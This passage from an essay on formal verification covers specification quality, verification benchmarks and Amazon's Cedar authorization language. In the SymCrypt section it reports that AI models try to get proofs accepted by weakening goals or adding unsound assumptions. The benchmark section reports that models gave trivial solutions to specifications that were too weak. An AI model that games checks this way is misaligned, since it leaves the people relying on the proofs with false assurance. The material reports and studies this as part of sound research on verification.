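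Symbolic Software later reported that Cryspen had also made a mistake in its formal description of certain processor instructions. Cryspen's proofs for the signature standard ML-DSA take this description as axioms, and false axioms can make anything provable, such as 2 = 5 in Lean's example. Symbolic Software also found two faults in the running ML-DSA code, and Cryspen fixed both on 4 March 2026.

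Bhargavan's claim holds if "verified code" means only Rust code with completed proofs, because the four faults that Kobeissi places inside the verified part were all in specifications or proofs. But customers could not tell from the documentation that some proofs had not been checked. Cryspen now promises in its *Security Policy* to publish an advisory for every release that fixes bugs. Bhargavan told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", according to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*.

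### Fetzer's argument that programs can't be proved correct

In 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* that verification as a general and completely reliable way to guarantee what a program will do was "not even a theoretical possibility". He thought people were using the word "program" for two different things. An algorithm is an abstract structure, so people can prove theorems about it. A program running on a computer is a physical process, and its behavior depends on circuits and memory chips that people can learn about only by observation.

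One reply, a post titled *Fetzer* on the System Safety mailing list, points out that Fetzer left out the specification against which a program is verified. If the specification is a statement that is always true, any program meets it and the proof takes one step, so verification is possible in at least some cases. This answers Fetzer only if he meant that nobody can prove anything about a real program. He was writing about performance, and a specification that every program meets guarantees nothing about how a program will perform.

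Paulson (2025) gives a stronger reply in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. Physicists also prove theorems about simplified mathematical models and use the results to predict what real objects will do. Newton's laws are inaccurate for electrons and black holes, but they were accurate enough to land people on the moon. In Paulson's view, Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary.

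The seL4 kernel's developers told Paulson that they still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the configurations it doesn't cover, the system's speed and how it works with other software. They also test verified code to confirm that its interface does what they intended.

Fetzer was right that a proof doesn't cover the machine. lean-zip's theorem remained true while Lean's runtime overwrote memory, and CompCert's proof relied on an incomplete description of a processor. But his argument applies equally to every part of a program, so it gives no reason to expect fewer bugs in the proved parts. Yet Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimizations, and Fonseca and colleagues found none in the verified protocols. The faults were in programs, specifications and formal models, which people can correct, rather than in the physical machine that concerned Fetzer.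 However, these searches were not designed to find failing hardware.

Paulson recalls a more practical critique from 1989 by his colleague Avra Cohn, who objected to misleading claims about how much people had verified. Her criticism fits lean-zip and libcrux better than Fetzer's, because in both cases the claims about what was verified covered code or proofs that nobody had checked.

Proofs can also cover compiled code. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes OSS-Verify, which proves properties of compiled RISC-V programs, so its users don't have to trust the compiler or the runtime library. A proof of this kind about all of lean-zip would have had to deal with the runtime's faulty addition. OSS-Verify takes its specification from a fuzz harness, a short program that passes generated inputs to a library. The proof covers only the calls that the harness makes, within a limit of 64 MB, and the program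 may use only one thread.

People need to read the harness and the exact theorem statements, but they have almost no need to read the proofs, which typically run to about 600,000 lines. They also have to trust the Rocq proof checker, the computer it runs on, and the models of the processor and operating system.

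## Whether models can write specifications and people can check them

If people stop reading code, mistakes in specifications become more dangerous, because a proof can succeed against a wrong specification and nobody will look at the program. Mistral's argument therefore depends on models writing good specifications or people recognising bad ones. Since 2025, researchers have built several benchmarks that test whether models can write good specifications, but they have done far fewer experiments on whether people can recognise bad ones.

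### Sound and complete specifications

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, published 189 small programming tasks in Lean, each with a description in English, a program, a specification and tests. One task is to remove the element at position `k` from an array. With simpler names, the program and its specification look like this:

```lean
def dropAt (a : Array Int) (k : Nat) : Array Int := a.eraseIdx! k

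def dropAt_pre (a : Array Int) (k : Nat) : Prop := k < a.size

def dropAt_post (a : Array Int) (k : Nat) (out : Array Int) : Prop :=
  out.size = a.size - 1 ∧
  (∀ i, i < k → out[i]! = a[i]!) ∧
  (∀ i, k ≤ i → i < out.size → out[i]! = a[i + 1]!)
```

The precondition limits `k` to positions that exist, counting from 0. The postcondition requires that the output be one element shorter than the input, that the elements before `k` stay where they are, and that the elements after `k` move one place to the left.

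A specification is sound if it rejects every wrong program and complete if it accepts every right one. In terms of sets, let R be the right programs and S the programs that satisfy the specification. Soundness means S ⊆ R, and completeness means R ⊆ S. Small changes to the example can break either property:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Omit the last line of the postcondition | Unsound, because a program could put zeros everywhere from `k` onwards |
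| Also require the output to be in order | Incomplete, because right programs fail on unsorted arrays |
| Narrow the precondition to `k < a.size - 1` | Unsound, because a program could mishandle the last element |
| Widen the precondition to `k < a.size + 1` | Incomplete, because no program can remove an element that doesn't exist |

Tightening a postcondition makes a specification harder to satisfy, but narrowing a precondition makes it easier because the program has fewer inputs to handle. `InOrder`, the sorting specification that `throwAway` satisfied, is complete but not sound.

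*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses the two words the other way round, so a sound specification accepts valid programs and a complete one rejects incorrect programs. The terms "too weak" (accepts a wrong program) and "too strict" (rejects a right one) avoid the confusion.

### Testing a specification

You can test a specification before anyone has written a program by checking it against an input and its correct output. If the specification rejects the pair, it is too strict. You can then change the output so that it is wrong, and if the specification accepts the new pair, it is too weak.

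Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote in Dafny, a language with an automatic verifier, for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and the result to contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". For the lists `[1, 2, 3]` and `[2, 3, 4]`, it gives these verdicts:

| Output | Right? | Accepted? |
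|---|---|---|
| `[2, 3]` | Yes | Yes |
| `[2, 5]` | No | No |
| `[2, 2, 3]` | No | No |
| `[2]` | No | **Yes** |
| `[]` | No | **Yes** |

The specification did not require the result to include all the common elements. Replacing "implies" with "if and only if" in one line fixed this. Lahiri scores a specification by the share of altered outputs it rejects, which would be two out of four here. The score is informative only if the alterations resemble mistakes that programmers or models make.

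Unlike Hickey's check, which inserts bugs into the program, altering outputs involves no proof that might fail for an unrelated reason.

*CLEVER* (2025), a benchmark of 161 Lean tasks, uses a stricter test. The model has to prove that its specification is equivalent to a human-written one it didn't see when writing its own. The proof covers every input, whereas VERINA's tests cover only a median of 5 right examples and 12 wrong ones per task. But if the human-written specification is wrong, a specification proved equivalent to it is wrong too. CLEVER's theorem compares the programs that satisfy each specification, so two specifications that no program can satisfy count as equivalent, however different they are.

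### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Ye and colleagues tested general-purpose models in 2025 and found that specifications were harder to write than code, and proofs much harder than both. OpenAI's o3, the best of them, got 72.6% of programs and 52.3% of specifications right, but only 4.9% of proofs. The best result on CLEVER was 1 of 161 tasks completed from English description to proved program.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can write a program and its proof from a finished specification, which the paper calls vericoding, as a counterpart to vibe coding. It does not test whether models can write the specification. Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 specifications and tested nine models. In Dafny, 82% of the tasks were solved by at least one model, compared with 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. The best single model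 solved 18% in Lean.

Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions from their benchmark and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. Where a Dafny specification was weak, the models gave trivial solutions, which the verifier correctly accepted.

Three works from 2026 report much higher scores. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters ran three AI agents on CLEVER. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues trained models to write specifications and tested them on VERINA. Ganguly and colleagues ran EasyProver on VERINA's proofs.

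| Task | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA: write the program | 72.6% | 92.6%, with test cases in the prompt |
| VERINA: write the specification | 52.3% | 84.5%, or 91.9% with test cases in the prompt |
| VERINA: prove that the program meets the specification | 4.9% | All 189 tasks proved or disproved |
| CLEVER: write a specification and prove it equivalent to the reference | 3 of 161 | 67 of 161 |
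| CLEVER: write a program and prove that it meets the reference | 14 of 161 | 105 of 161 |
| CLEVER: both | 1 of 161 | 59 of 161 |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because CLEVER's first models had different tools and only ten minutes per task. Some low scores probably reflect trouble with Lean's format more than inability to program. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 got only 57% of VERINA's programs right, fewer than o3 had a year earlier. Still, finding the proof is no longer the obvious obstacle on tasks of this size. *VeriBench* (2026) identifies stating the theorem as a bottleneck at least as severe as finding the proof.

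### Half of CLEVER's reference specifications were wrong

Agents scored low on CLEVER's equivalence test mostly because of problems in its human-written reference specifications. Sosso and colleagues found that 80 of the 161 specifications were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of their findings.

In 48 of the 80, the mistake was a slip in expressing the idea in Lean. The most common slip was writing "and" where the author meant "if … then". Suppose a function should return an element of a list whenever the list isn't empty:

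```lean
input ≠ [] → result ∈ input   -- intended
input ≠ [] ∧ result ∈ input   -- written
```

The second line requires the input not to be empty. No program controls its own input, so none can satisfy this when the list is empty. The two lines differ by one character, and a reader who already knows what the function should do could easily miss the difference. In 21 of the faulty specifications, the author had misinterpreted the description.

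Another 13 tasks had sound references, but their descriptions allowed more than one sensible reading, and the agents had formalised a different reading from the reference's. The readings usually differed on unusual inputs. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write a specification for each reasonable reading of 105 tasks. Only 15 of the 290 specifications it wrote matched the reference.

Claude wrote a valid specification for 98.8% of the tasks if any defensible reading counts as a success. That figure is less certain than the count of faulty references because it depends on the agent's own judgement, which Sosso and colleagues inspected but CLEVER's creators did not review.

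Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty reference specifications. In 34 cases, Claude wrote a program and proved that it met a faulty specification. This was most common where the mistake had weakened the specification, since a weaker specification is easier to meet.

### AuXSpec and specifications that can be run

Good specifications are often impossible to run, which makes them hard to test. These two definitions both describe square numbers:

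```lean
def Square (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ m, m * m = n

def squareTest (n : Nat) : Bool :=
  (List.range (n + 1)).any fun m => m * m == n
```

`Square` is the natural definition, but a computer using it directly to check 7 would try one number after another and never stop. `squareTest` tries only the numbers from 0 to `n`, so it always finishes. A short proof shows that the two agree, because no number larger than `n` has `n` as its square.

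Wang and colleagues' system, AuXSpec, pairs postconditions in this way. A model writes one version for people to read and for use in proofs. If Lean can't derive an executable version, the model writes that too. Tests then run automatically, and their results hold for both versions if the two are equivalent. This makes testing practical for reinforcement learning, which Wang and colleagues used to train two open models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters. They gave partial credit for outputs that compiled or passed some of the checks, but none for hard-coded answers.

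On 300 test problems, the larger model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 4.5% to 65.7%. Claude Opus 5 scored 57.7%. The larger model also beat Opus on VERINA, by 84.5% to 77.8%, although it had not trained on VERINA's problems.

Training used tests and language-model judges but not the equivalence proofs, which take longer. When Wang and colleagues later tried to prove equivalence for all 3,037 problems they had built, they found errors in 31 that had passed every test and judge. Nineteen of these were in the version that never runs.

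Even a completed equivalence proof can't detect a misunderstanding that affects both versions. Expert review found nine such errors among the 300 test problems. Experts also checked 100 of the trained models' accepted specifications and confirmed 90. All the errors concerned which inputs were valid. At that 90% rate, and if errors were independent, the specifications for a program's 20 functions would all be correct only about 12% of the time.

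The problems were also unusually favourable, because they came from programming websites and each had a full description, a single function to write and known answers to test against. A request for a new feature seldom has any of these.

### Finding out what the user meant

Lahiri, of Microsoft Research, works on requests that are unclear from the start. Someone who asks a program to "remove duplicates" from `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]` may want `[1, 2, 3, 4]` or `[1, 3, 4]`. Each result has a good specification, and only the user knows which result is right.

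Lahiri calls the translation of a user's wishes into checkable statements intent formalization, and argues that it should be a research priority. He includes statements of increasing strength:

- tests, which give the right output for one input;
- contracts that a program checks as it runs;
- logical contracts that a verifier proves for every input;
- special-purpose languages, in which the specification is so complete that a tool can generate the program from it.

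A team can start with a few tests and add stronger statements where mistakes would be serious. The system TiCoder starts with tests. It generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user about those inputs. For a program that finds shared elements, it might ask whether `[1, 2, 2]` and `[2, 2, 3]` should give `[2, 2]`. If the user says no, TiCoder discards every candidate that keeps duplicates.

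In a study of 15 professional developers, participants correctly judged AI-generated code 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it. The effect is large, but the study was small and used benchmark problems. The method can't help when all the candidate programs share a misunderstanding, because their outputs won't differ and the user won't get a question.

Models have had some success writing stronger statements about real software. In large Java projects with hundreds of known bugs, the postconditions they wrote caught one bug in eight. The open problems Lahiri lists include scaling beyond benchmarks and validating specifications when there is no right answer to compare them with.

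### How well people read specifications

The most direct experiment is in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023). It used signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for describing behavior over time, for example that a robot must never touch a red square and must reach the flag within ten steps. Each of the 62 participants saw 30 pairs of a starting position in a game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team's plans. For each pair, they had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some plan that met it would lose, or no plan could meet it.

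The average score was 45%. Since half of the specifications were valid, someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly but usually misjudged ones that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan, which would have caused them to miss the kind of fault that makes a specification too weak.

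Translating the formulas into English made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English. People who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the 13 who rated themselves familiar with the subject were as confident when wrong as when right.

The result doesn't transfer directly to Lean. Most participants had little background in formal methods, the task was new to all of them, and imagining every possible plan is harder than reading `dropAt_post`. In an earlier study that Siu and colleagues cite, students taking a course on the specification language Z did better. They recognised symbols correctly 89% of the time and interpreted logical implications correctly 79% of the time, but were correct only 63% of the time on incomplete operations.

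The experiment does undermine the assumption that formal specifications are easy to read. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic, and none had tested it on anyone but its own authors.

Recent studies with Lean and Dafny have looked at writing:

- *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026) analysed seven people translating mathematics into Lean with and without AI.
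- Carreira et al. (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?*, gave 14 students two Dafny problems, with ChatGPT available for one of them.
- *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) found that a tool for writing specifications and proof hints made seven Dafny students faster and more successful.

Hickey has drafted, but not yet run, a reading test that would include Lean. Readers would answer questions about five specifications. One question about each would have no answer in the specification. Another specification would contain a deliberately wrong clause to catch people who answer from memory.

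The benchmarks provide indirect evidence of how well experts check specifications. At least two of VERINA's authors reviewed each task, but *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) later reported problems in 16 of the 189 specifications. Expert review did better on AuXSpec's 300 test problems. It found errors in 21, and proving every program correct revealed only one more. Careful experts can evidently catch most mistakes in short specifications with clear descriptions. They may have missed more than these figures show, though, because a program can be proved correct even when its specification is too weak.

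### When the specification is as long as the code

The median program in VERINA is nine lines long, and the median specification is four. But the longest specification is 62 lines, compared with 38 for the longest program. For `dropAt`, the program is a single call to a library function, while the specification has four conditions. Anyone who knows the library would read the program faster than the specification.

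Specifications save the most reading when a task is easy to state but hard to do efficiently. One VERINA program finds the length of a list's longest increasing subsequence, which is the largest number of elements you can pick, in their original order, so that each is larger than the last. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* shows the specification, which lists every subsequence, keeps the increasing ones and requires the result to be the greatest length among them. A list of 50 numbers has about 10¹⁵ subsequences, so the specification would be too slow to use as a program, but it is much easier to understand than a fast algorithm.

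Reading a formal specification instead of the code saves little time when a program consists of rules that somebody decided. The planted-bug experiments in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) included a function for the fuel that aircraft must keep in reserve. The international rule is 30 minutes for jets and 45 for piston aircraft. A formal specification would contain the same two cases as the code, so reading it would take as long.

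A specification written by a model wouldn't be any more reliable than the model's code. Zietsman swapped two numbers in a program and asked several models to review it. In all five of its runs, Claude stated that the swapped values were the official rule. If a model made this mistake in both its specification and its code, the proof would succeed, and the only way to catch the error would be to look up the rule.

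### What specifications leave out

Zietsman sorts the defects that specifications miss into five categories:

| Category | Example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A: someone could have specified it but didn't | An unusual input or an error message | Better specifications |
| B: specifying it would cost too much | Every combination of many settings | Tests on generated inputs |
| C: it depends on the running system | A network that partly fails | Monitoring in operation |
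| D: it concerns the structure of the code | A half-finished move to a new design | Automatic rules about structure, then AI review |
| E: the specification describes the wrong thing | A feature that works but doesn't meet users' needs | Testing with users |

Zietsman calls this classification untested and expects its boundaries to move as tools improve. Some defects fit more than one category. For example, a timing leak belongs in A if the specification could have ruled it out, but also in C because timing depends on the processor.

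Side effects mostly belong in A. For example, a function that calculates the right price might also overwrite a file. In Lean, a function's type normally shows whether it can have side effects. In many other languages it doesn't, so the specification has to rule them out. Usability and whether anyone wanted the feature belong in E. A proof could show that a cancel button works on every page, but not that customers can find it.

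A proof shows that a program satisfies its specification. If the specification doesn't mention something, a program can do it well, badly or maliciously and still satisfy the specification. `dropAt_pre`, for example, excludes positions beyond the end of the array. A careless author could return an empty array for these, and the caller might never notice the mistake.

A hostile author can also exploit gaps in a specification. Suppose a specification for a payment program requires the right amount to move from the buyer to the seller. A program that does this and also sends the buyer's card number to a stranger still meets the specification. A reviewer might notice the extra line, but not if everyone has stopped reading the code because it comes with a proof. The trivial solutions in Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark show that a model can exploit a gap without bad intentions, since it only has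 to produce something that the verifier accepts.

### Making mistakes easier to find

Automatic tests of specifications take little compute and are a good first filter, but they miss many problems. For each task, *Certified Program Synthesis* checks whether the specification accepts the known right answer and whether it would also accept a different one. For VERINA, this took nine minutes on a laptop and found 13 of the 16 problems. For CLEVER, it found 18, far fewer than the 80 that Sosso and colleagues found by having agents compare specifications and explain the differences.

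Another approach is to show people examples instead of formulas. Harmonic's prover Aristotle disproved 23 of VERINA's theorems. One was about a program that returns the `k` most frequent numbers in a list, and Aristotle's counterexample was the list `[4, 1, 2, 1, 4]` with `k` equal to 2. Both 4 and 1 appear twice. The specification requires 4 to be listed first because it comes first in the input, and someone who had never seen Lean could say whether that order matters.

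*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that generates examples of behavior satisfying a formula, so users can see where the formula differs from what they meant. The paper reports that the tool was useful even for people trained in logic, but it didn't measure how many mistakes the tool caught. Siu and colleagues also recommend showing people examples, and suggest asking them to choose among several specifications, because asking them to approve a single one encourages them to say yes.

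People can also focus on a few specifications that many functions share. A class invariant is a property that a data structure must keep after every operation, such as the balance rule of an AVL tree. Lahiri says that one well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions, which would make careful reading practical. But an invariant alone can be too weak. An insertion function that never adds the new item still keeps an AVL tree balanced, so insertion also needs its own specification.

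## Amazon's Cedar as a verified product in daily use

Cedar is a language companies use to write rules about who may do what in their software. Amazon developed it and uses it in cloud services such as Amazon Verified Permissions. Cedar's specification is a Lean program, so Amazon can run it every night and compare its output with the product's.

A Cedar rule is called a policy, and it either permits or forbids something:

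```
permit (principal, action, resource)
when { resource has owner && resource.owner == principal };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"edit", resource in Folder::"Trash");
```

The first policy lets people do anything with documents they own. The second stops everyone, owners included, from editing documents in the trash. When Alice tries to edit a document, the application sends the request to Cedar, which allows it if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does.

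### Two programs and seven properties

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe the team's process:

1. Write a simple model of each core component in Lean.
2. Prove that the model has certain properties.
3. Write the product in Rust, with the optimizations and error messages that the model lacks.
4. Generate random policies, data and requests, give them to both programs and compare the answers.
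5. Test the parts that have no model directly, for example by printing a policy, reading it back in and checking that nothing has changed.

The Cedar team does not release a new version until the model, proofs and comparison tests are up to date, according to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*.

The core of the model is short. With simpler names, it looks roughly like this, together with one of the theorems:

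```lean
def authorize (policies : List Policy) (r : Request) (e : Entities) : Decision :=
  let permits := satisfied .permit policies r e
  let forbids := satisfied .forbid policies r e
  if forbids.isEmpty && !permits.isEmpty then .allow else .deny

theorem forbid_wins (policies : List Policy) (r : Request) (e : Entities)
    (h : (satisfied .forbid policies r e).isEmpty = false) :
    authorize policies r e = .deny := by
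  simp [authorize, h]
```

The theorem means that if any forbid policy applies, the answer is no. The team also proved six other properties:

- If no permit policy applies, Cedar denies the request.
- If Cedar allows a request, some permit policy applied.
- The order of the policies, and any duplicates, make no difference.
- When Cedar speeds things up by checking only the policies relevant to a request, the answer stays the same.
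- If the validator, which checks policies before anyone uses them, accepts a policy, that policy never causes a type error.
- Every function finishes.

The first two are equivalent, since the only possible decisions are allow and deny. The validator's property was by far the hardest to prove. It matters for security because Cedar ignores a policy that causes an error, so a misspelt attribute in a forbid policy could quietly lift the ban.

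The sizes in 2024, in lines of code, were:

| Component | Lean model | Lean proofs | Rust product | Rust tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator and authorizer | 897 | 347 | 4,877 | 7,061 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 | 9,798 |
| Parser | none | none | 4,114 | 3,599 |
| Custom sets and maps | 244 | 681 | none | none |
| **Total** | **1,673** | **5,714** | **15,693** | **20,458** |

According to Lean's own summary, the models are about a tenth the size of the product. Excluding the parser, which has no model, they are about a seventh. That is still much less to read for someone who only wants to know what Cedar decides and why.

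### A hundred million comparisons a night

The proofs apply to the model, and only testing connects the model to the Rust code that customers run. *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026) reports about 100 million comparisons a night. At that rate, an input that the test generator produces once in ten billion runs has about a 1% chance of turning up in one night and a 97% chance over a year, but an input that the generator can't produce will never be tested.

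The quality of the generator therefore matters as much as the number of runs. If it created policies and data independently, most policies would refer to things that don't exist, and the tests would mainly exercise the error handling. The team's generator first creates a schema, which lists the types of user, resource and action, then data that fit the schema, and then policies and requests about those data. Even so, 35.5% of the conditions in a typical run were just "true" or "false". The team added another generator that reduced that share to 9.7%.

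This takes a lot of work to build and maintain. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (Ng, Mittelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first working generator took about six months and 5,400 lines of Rust. Developers then had to change it in 39 of the next 41 months to keep up with Cedar.

Ng and colleagues built a replacement by having Claude Opus 5 rewrite the validator's rules as 159 logical relations and prove that they match the original. A tool then derived a generator of about 54,500 lines from these relations. The researchers also proved properties of the generator, including that at least 27% of its schemas allow more than one combination of user type, action and resource type, provided its settings make such schemas possible. Proof can therefore improve the tests as well, because it is easy to miss that a generator almost never produces interesting inputs unless someone calculates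 the odds.

### What the proofs and the tests found

By 2024 the team had found these bugs:

| Method | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Writing the model and the proofs | 4 |
| Comparing Rust with Lean | 10 |
| Testing properties of the Rust code directly | 11 |

The four bugs found through proofs were all in the validator's design. One made the validator run forever on inputs so rare that random testing had missed them. Comparing the Rust version with the model mostly revealed places where the two interpreted a rule differently. For example, the Rust version accepted internet addresses containing octal numbers and the model didn't. At least once the error was in the model, which rejected the valid address `::`.

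An early version of Cedar could report the length of a piece of text, but the model and the product measured length in different units. A flag emoji, for instance, is one visible symbol but several characters and even more bytes. The team decided the feature would confuse users and dropped it from the language. A proof about either program alone would not have revealed this disagreement.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their random tests missed, including the endless loop. Five were in the parsers or public functions, where the tests never tried malformed input or never called the function. The most worrying bug was in the Rust version of `in`, the operation that checks, for example, whether a user belongs to a group. The tests hadn't generated an input that exposed it. The team fixed it before making Cedar open source, but anyone writing a proof about the Rust code would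 have had to deal with it.

People still read the model and the theorem statements, decide what the generators should cover, and review the Rust code, especially the parts with no model. New features begin as written proposals, and formalizing one for dates and times forced the team to clear up ambiguities in the text.

### Correct answers to the wrong question

In July and August 2026, security databases listed three vulnerabilities in software that connects applications to Cedar:

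- The Java library sends requests to the Rust engine in a format where the key `__entity` marks a reference to a user or resource. The library didn't stop ordinary data from using that key. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-55772*, an attacker who could choose the keys might pass off plain data as such a reference, if a policy relied on it.
- The same library failed to escape text when turning values into Cedar expressions, so attackers could insert policy code of their own, as OSV's *CVE-2026-55773* (2026) explains.
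- A component for the web framework Express.js translates web requests into Cedar actions. OSV's *CVE-2026-49473* (2026) describes how an attacker could get past the access check by altering the query string, the part of a web address after the question mark.

In all three cases, the fault arose before the request reached Cedar's engine, so the engine could behave exactly as its model requires. The proofs did not cover the libraries, much as lean-zip's proofs did not cover its archive parser.

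The engine will also correctly enforce a policy that doesn't match what its author intended. *AutoCedar* (2026) tested AI-written policies against 200 reference policies. When a model wrote the policies directly, 66% were equivalent to the reference. That rose to 89% with a system that first set a formal target, then returned Cedar's error reports and counterexamples to the model.

Amazon has built tools to catch such mistakes. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes five analyses, including checks for whether a set of policies ever allows anything and whether two sets always give the same answer. A demonstration tool ran these analyses on eight example applications published by Cedar's own developers and found two possible mistakes in each of three applications.

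### Why Amazon didn't prove the Rust code

The team considered writing the whole product in Lean, which can compile to C. That would have removed the need to compare two programs. But few programmers know Lean, it lacks many libraries, and anyone investigating a fault might have to step through machine-generated C. A bug in Lean's compiler could also introduce memory errors that Rust would have prevented.

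Cedar's developers also considered verifying the Rust code directly, with Aeneas or a similar tool. In 2024 these tools couldn't handle much of Rust's standard library and supported only certain styles of code. The developers would probably have had to rewrite code to suit the tools with every release.

*Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* describes how another Amazon team took a different approach to replacing an existing Java authorization engine. The team wrote a new engine in Dafny, proved it correct and compiled it to readable Java. They still compared its behavior with the old engine's on 10¹⁵ samples from real use, because a proof couldn't show whether their specification matched the behavior customers already relied on.

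The tools for verifying Rust have improved greatly since 2024. Microsoft's SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows, contains Rust code that engineers wrote for production. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* reports proofs about 16,680 lines of deployed and experimental Rust for SymCrypt, slightly more code than Cedar's product contained in 2024. AI agents wrote most of the proofs.

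The proofs exposed several bugs. One function was supposed to return 255 if two lists of numbers matched and 0 if they didn't, but it could return 255 for lists that differed because it shifted a value by 8 bits instead of 16. Testing had separately found another of these bugs, and an outside audit had found a third.

Even so, Amazon hasn't replaced Cedar's comparison tests. Pant and Torlak both describe them as current practice in 2026, and Torlak's analyses also went into production as Rust programs that Amazon tests daily against Lean originals. A proof about Cedar's Rust code now looks feasible. The specification usually needs the most expert attention, and the team already has one that people have read and used for years. But Aeneas still handles only part of Rust, and success with cryptography doesn't guarantee success with Cedar's code.

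### From half a day per line to a few dollars

People usually judge the effort of verification by seL4, an operating system kernel. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the commonly cited figures of 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, which works out to half a person-day and 23 lines of proof per line of code.

In *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025), the blogger microkerneldude calls a nearly identical summary "quite incorrect". The figures for seL4 depend heavily on what one counts. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, the proof covered only 7,500 of the 8,700 lines, and the whole project took about 25 person-years, including design, new tools and exploratory work that the final proof didn't use.

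With that caution, the later projects compare as follows:

| Project | What people proved things about | Proof lines per line | Effort per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | C code | 23 | Half a person-day |
| Cedar's validator, 2024 | Lean model | 9 | About 1/30 of a person-day |
| Torlak's analysis framework | Lean model | 10 | About 1/30 of a person-day |
| SymCrypt, 2026 | Rust code | 11 | A few dollars of AI use, plus human review |

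Writing the Cedar proofs took little effort long before AI agents could do it, mainly because a Lean model has no pointers, hardware or memory to reason about. Torlak also designed the proofs so that later ones could reuse earlier lemmas. Once the framework existed, modelling and proving all five analyses took one working day.

Verifying SymCrypt's algorithms has become much faster, partly because of AI. One mathematical layer of a single algorithm initially took about six months to verify. By September 2026, an agent needed about a week to formalize, write and verify a whole additional algorithm, and people spent a few days reviewing the result. Better tools account for some of the speedup, and Microsoft's researchers don't try to separate their effect from AI's. In another project, Ilya Sergey used Claude to help verify a safety checker for the programming language Move in 27 working days,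 compared with an estimated five to six months without AI.

Verification still takes a lot of expert attention. SymCrypt's core specifications are 2,827 lines long, about a sixth the length of the Rust code, and people must compare them closely with the published standards. They must also read the main theorems, because the models still try to get proofs accepted by weakening a goal or adding an unsound assumption.

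### Keeping proofs up to date

A proof script depends on the exact form of the definitions it uses. If someone swaps the two halves of `CorrectSort` so that the rearrangement comes first, the specification means the same, but a script that takes the first half as evidence that the output is in order will fail. New versions of Lean can also break scripts, as in the example that Leanstral repaired by changing `def` to `abbrev`. These failures are visible because Lean rejects the broken proof.

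Cedar's first models relied on Dafny's automatic verifier. In October 2023, its developers proposed moving to Lean, partly because complicated proofs needed more explicit detail to stay reliable. The validator proof grew from about 2,000 lines in Dafny to 4,686 in Lean, which the team accepted in return for easier maintenance. Torlak had similar trouble with 8,000 lines of Dafny that were fragile and hard to reuse.

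Torlak's records show what three new features cost, in person-days:

| Feature | Cedar's models and proofs | Analysis framework |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lists of allowed entities | 3 | Less than 1 |
| Dates and durations | 26 | 8 |
| Tags on users and resources | 1 | 4 |

Twenty-six days is a lot of work for date support, which most programming languages offer in a library, although that time includes refining the proposal as well as writing proofs.

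AI is well suited to repairing proofs, since the theorem is already stated and Lean reports the errors. To keep the theorem from changing, the SymCrypt project requires a person's approval before agents working on proofs can edit specifications, axioms or Rust code.

### When programs get longer

Cheaper proofs don't help much if Lean takes too long to process them. In a presentation in June 2026, Lean's developers said that program verification in proof assistants "has not scaled so far". They demonstrated the problem with a challenge from Andres Erbsen of Google. Its programs read a number `b`, copy it into `a`, and then repeatedly double `a` and subtract `b`, which leaves `a` equal to `b` each time. Every repetition needs the same small argument, so a program twice as long should take twice as long to verify, but with Lean's standard tactic framework it took more than twice as long. If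 every step had to go through everything accumulated so far, a program ten times as long would take about a hundred times as long to verify.

The developers responded with a new framework called SymM, which avoids copying expressions that several steps share and reuses facts from one step to the next. With SymM, the time rose in proportion to the length for up to 1,000 repetitions. Velvet, a verifier built in Lean, had been about three times slower than Dafny, but in preliminary results with SymM it was faster on 24 of 27 tests.

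AI doesn't remove this problem, because an agent has to wait for Lean after every attempt. Better tactics also make the agent's job easier. When Ng and colleagues rewrote AI-written proofs about another Amazon tool, Strata, using a tactic designed for the purpose, one of the main proofs shrank by about 90%.

Cedar has avoided the worst delays in proof checking because it is small. In 2024, Lean took 185 seconds to check all of Cedar's proofs and compile its models. The next big test for Lean is a project to verify Signal's encryption protocol and its Rust implementation. Lean's developers expect that the work would be "too slow and painful" without SymM.

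### How much software is like Cedar

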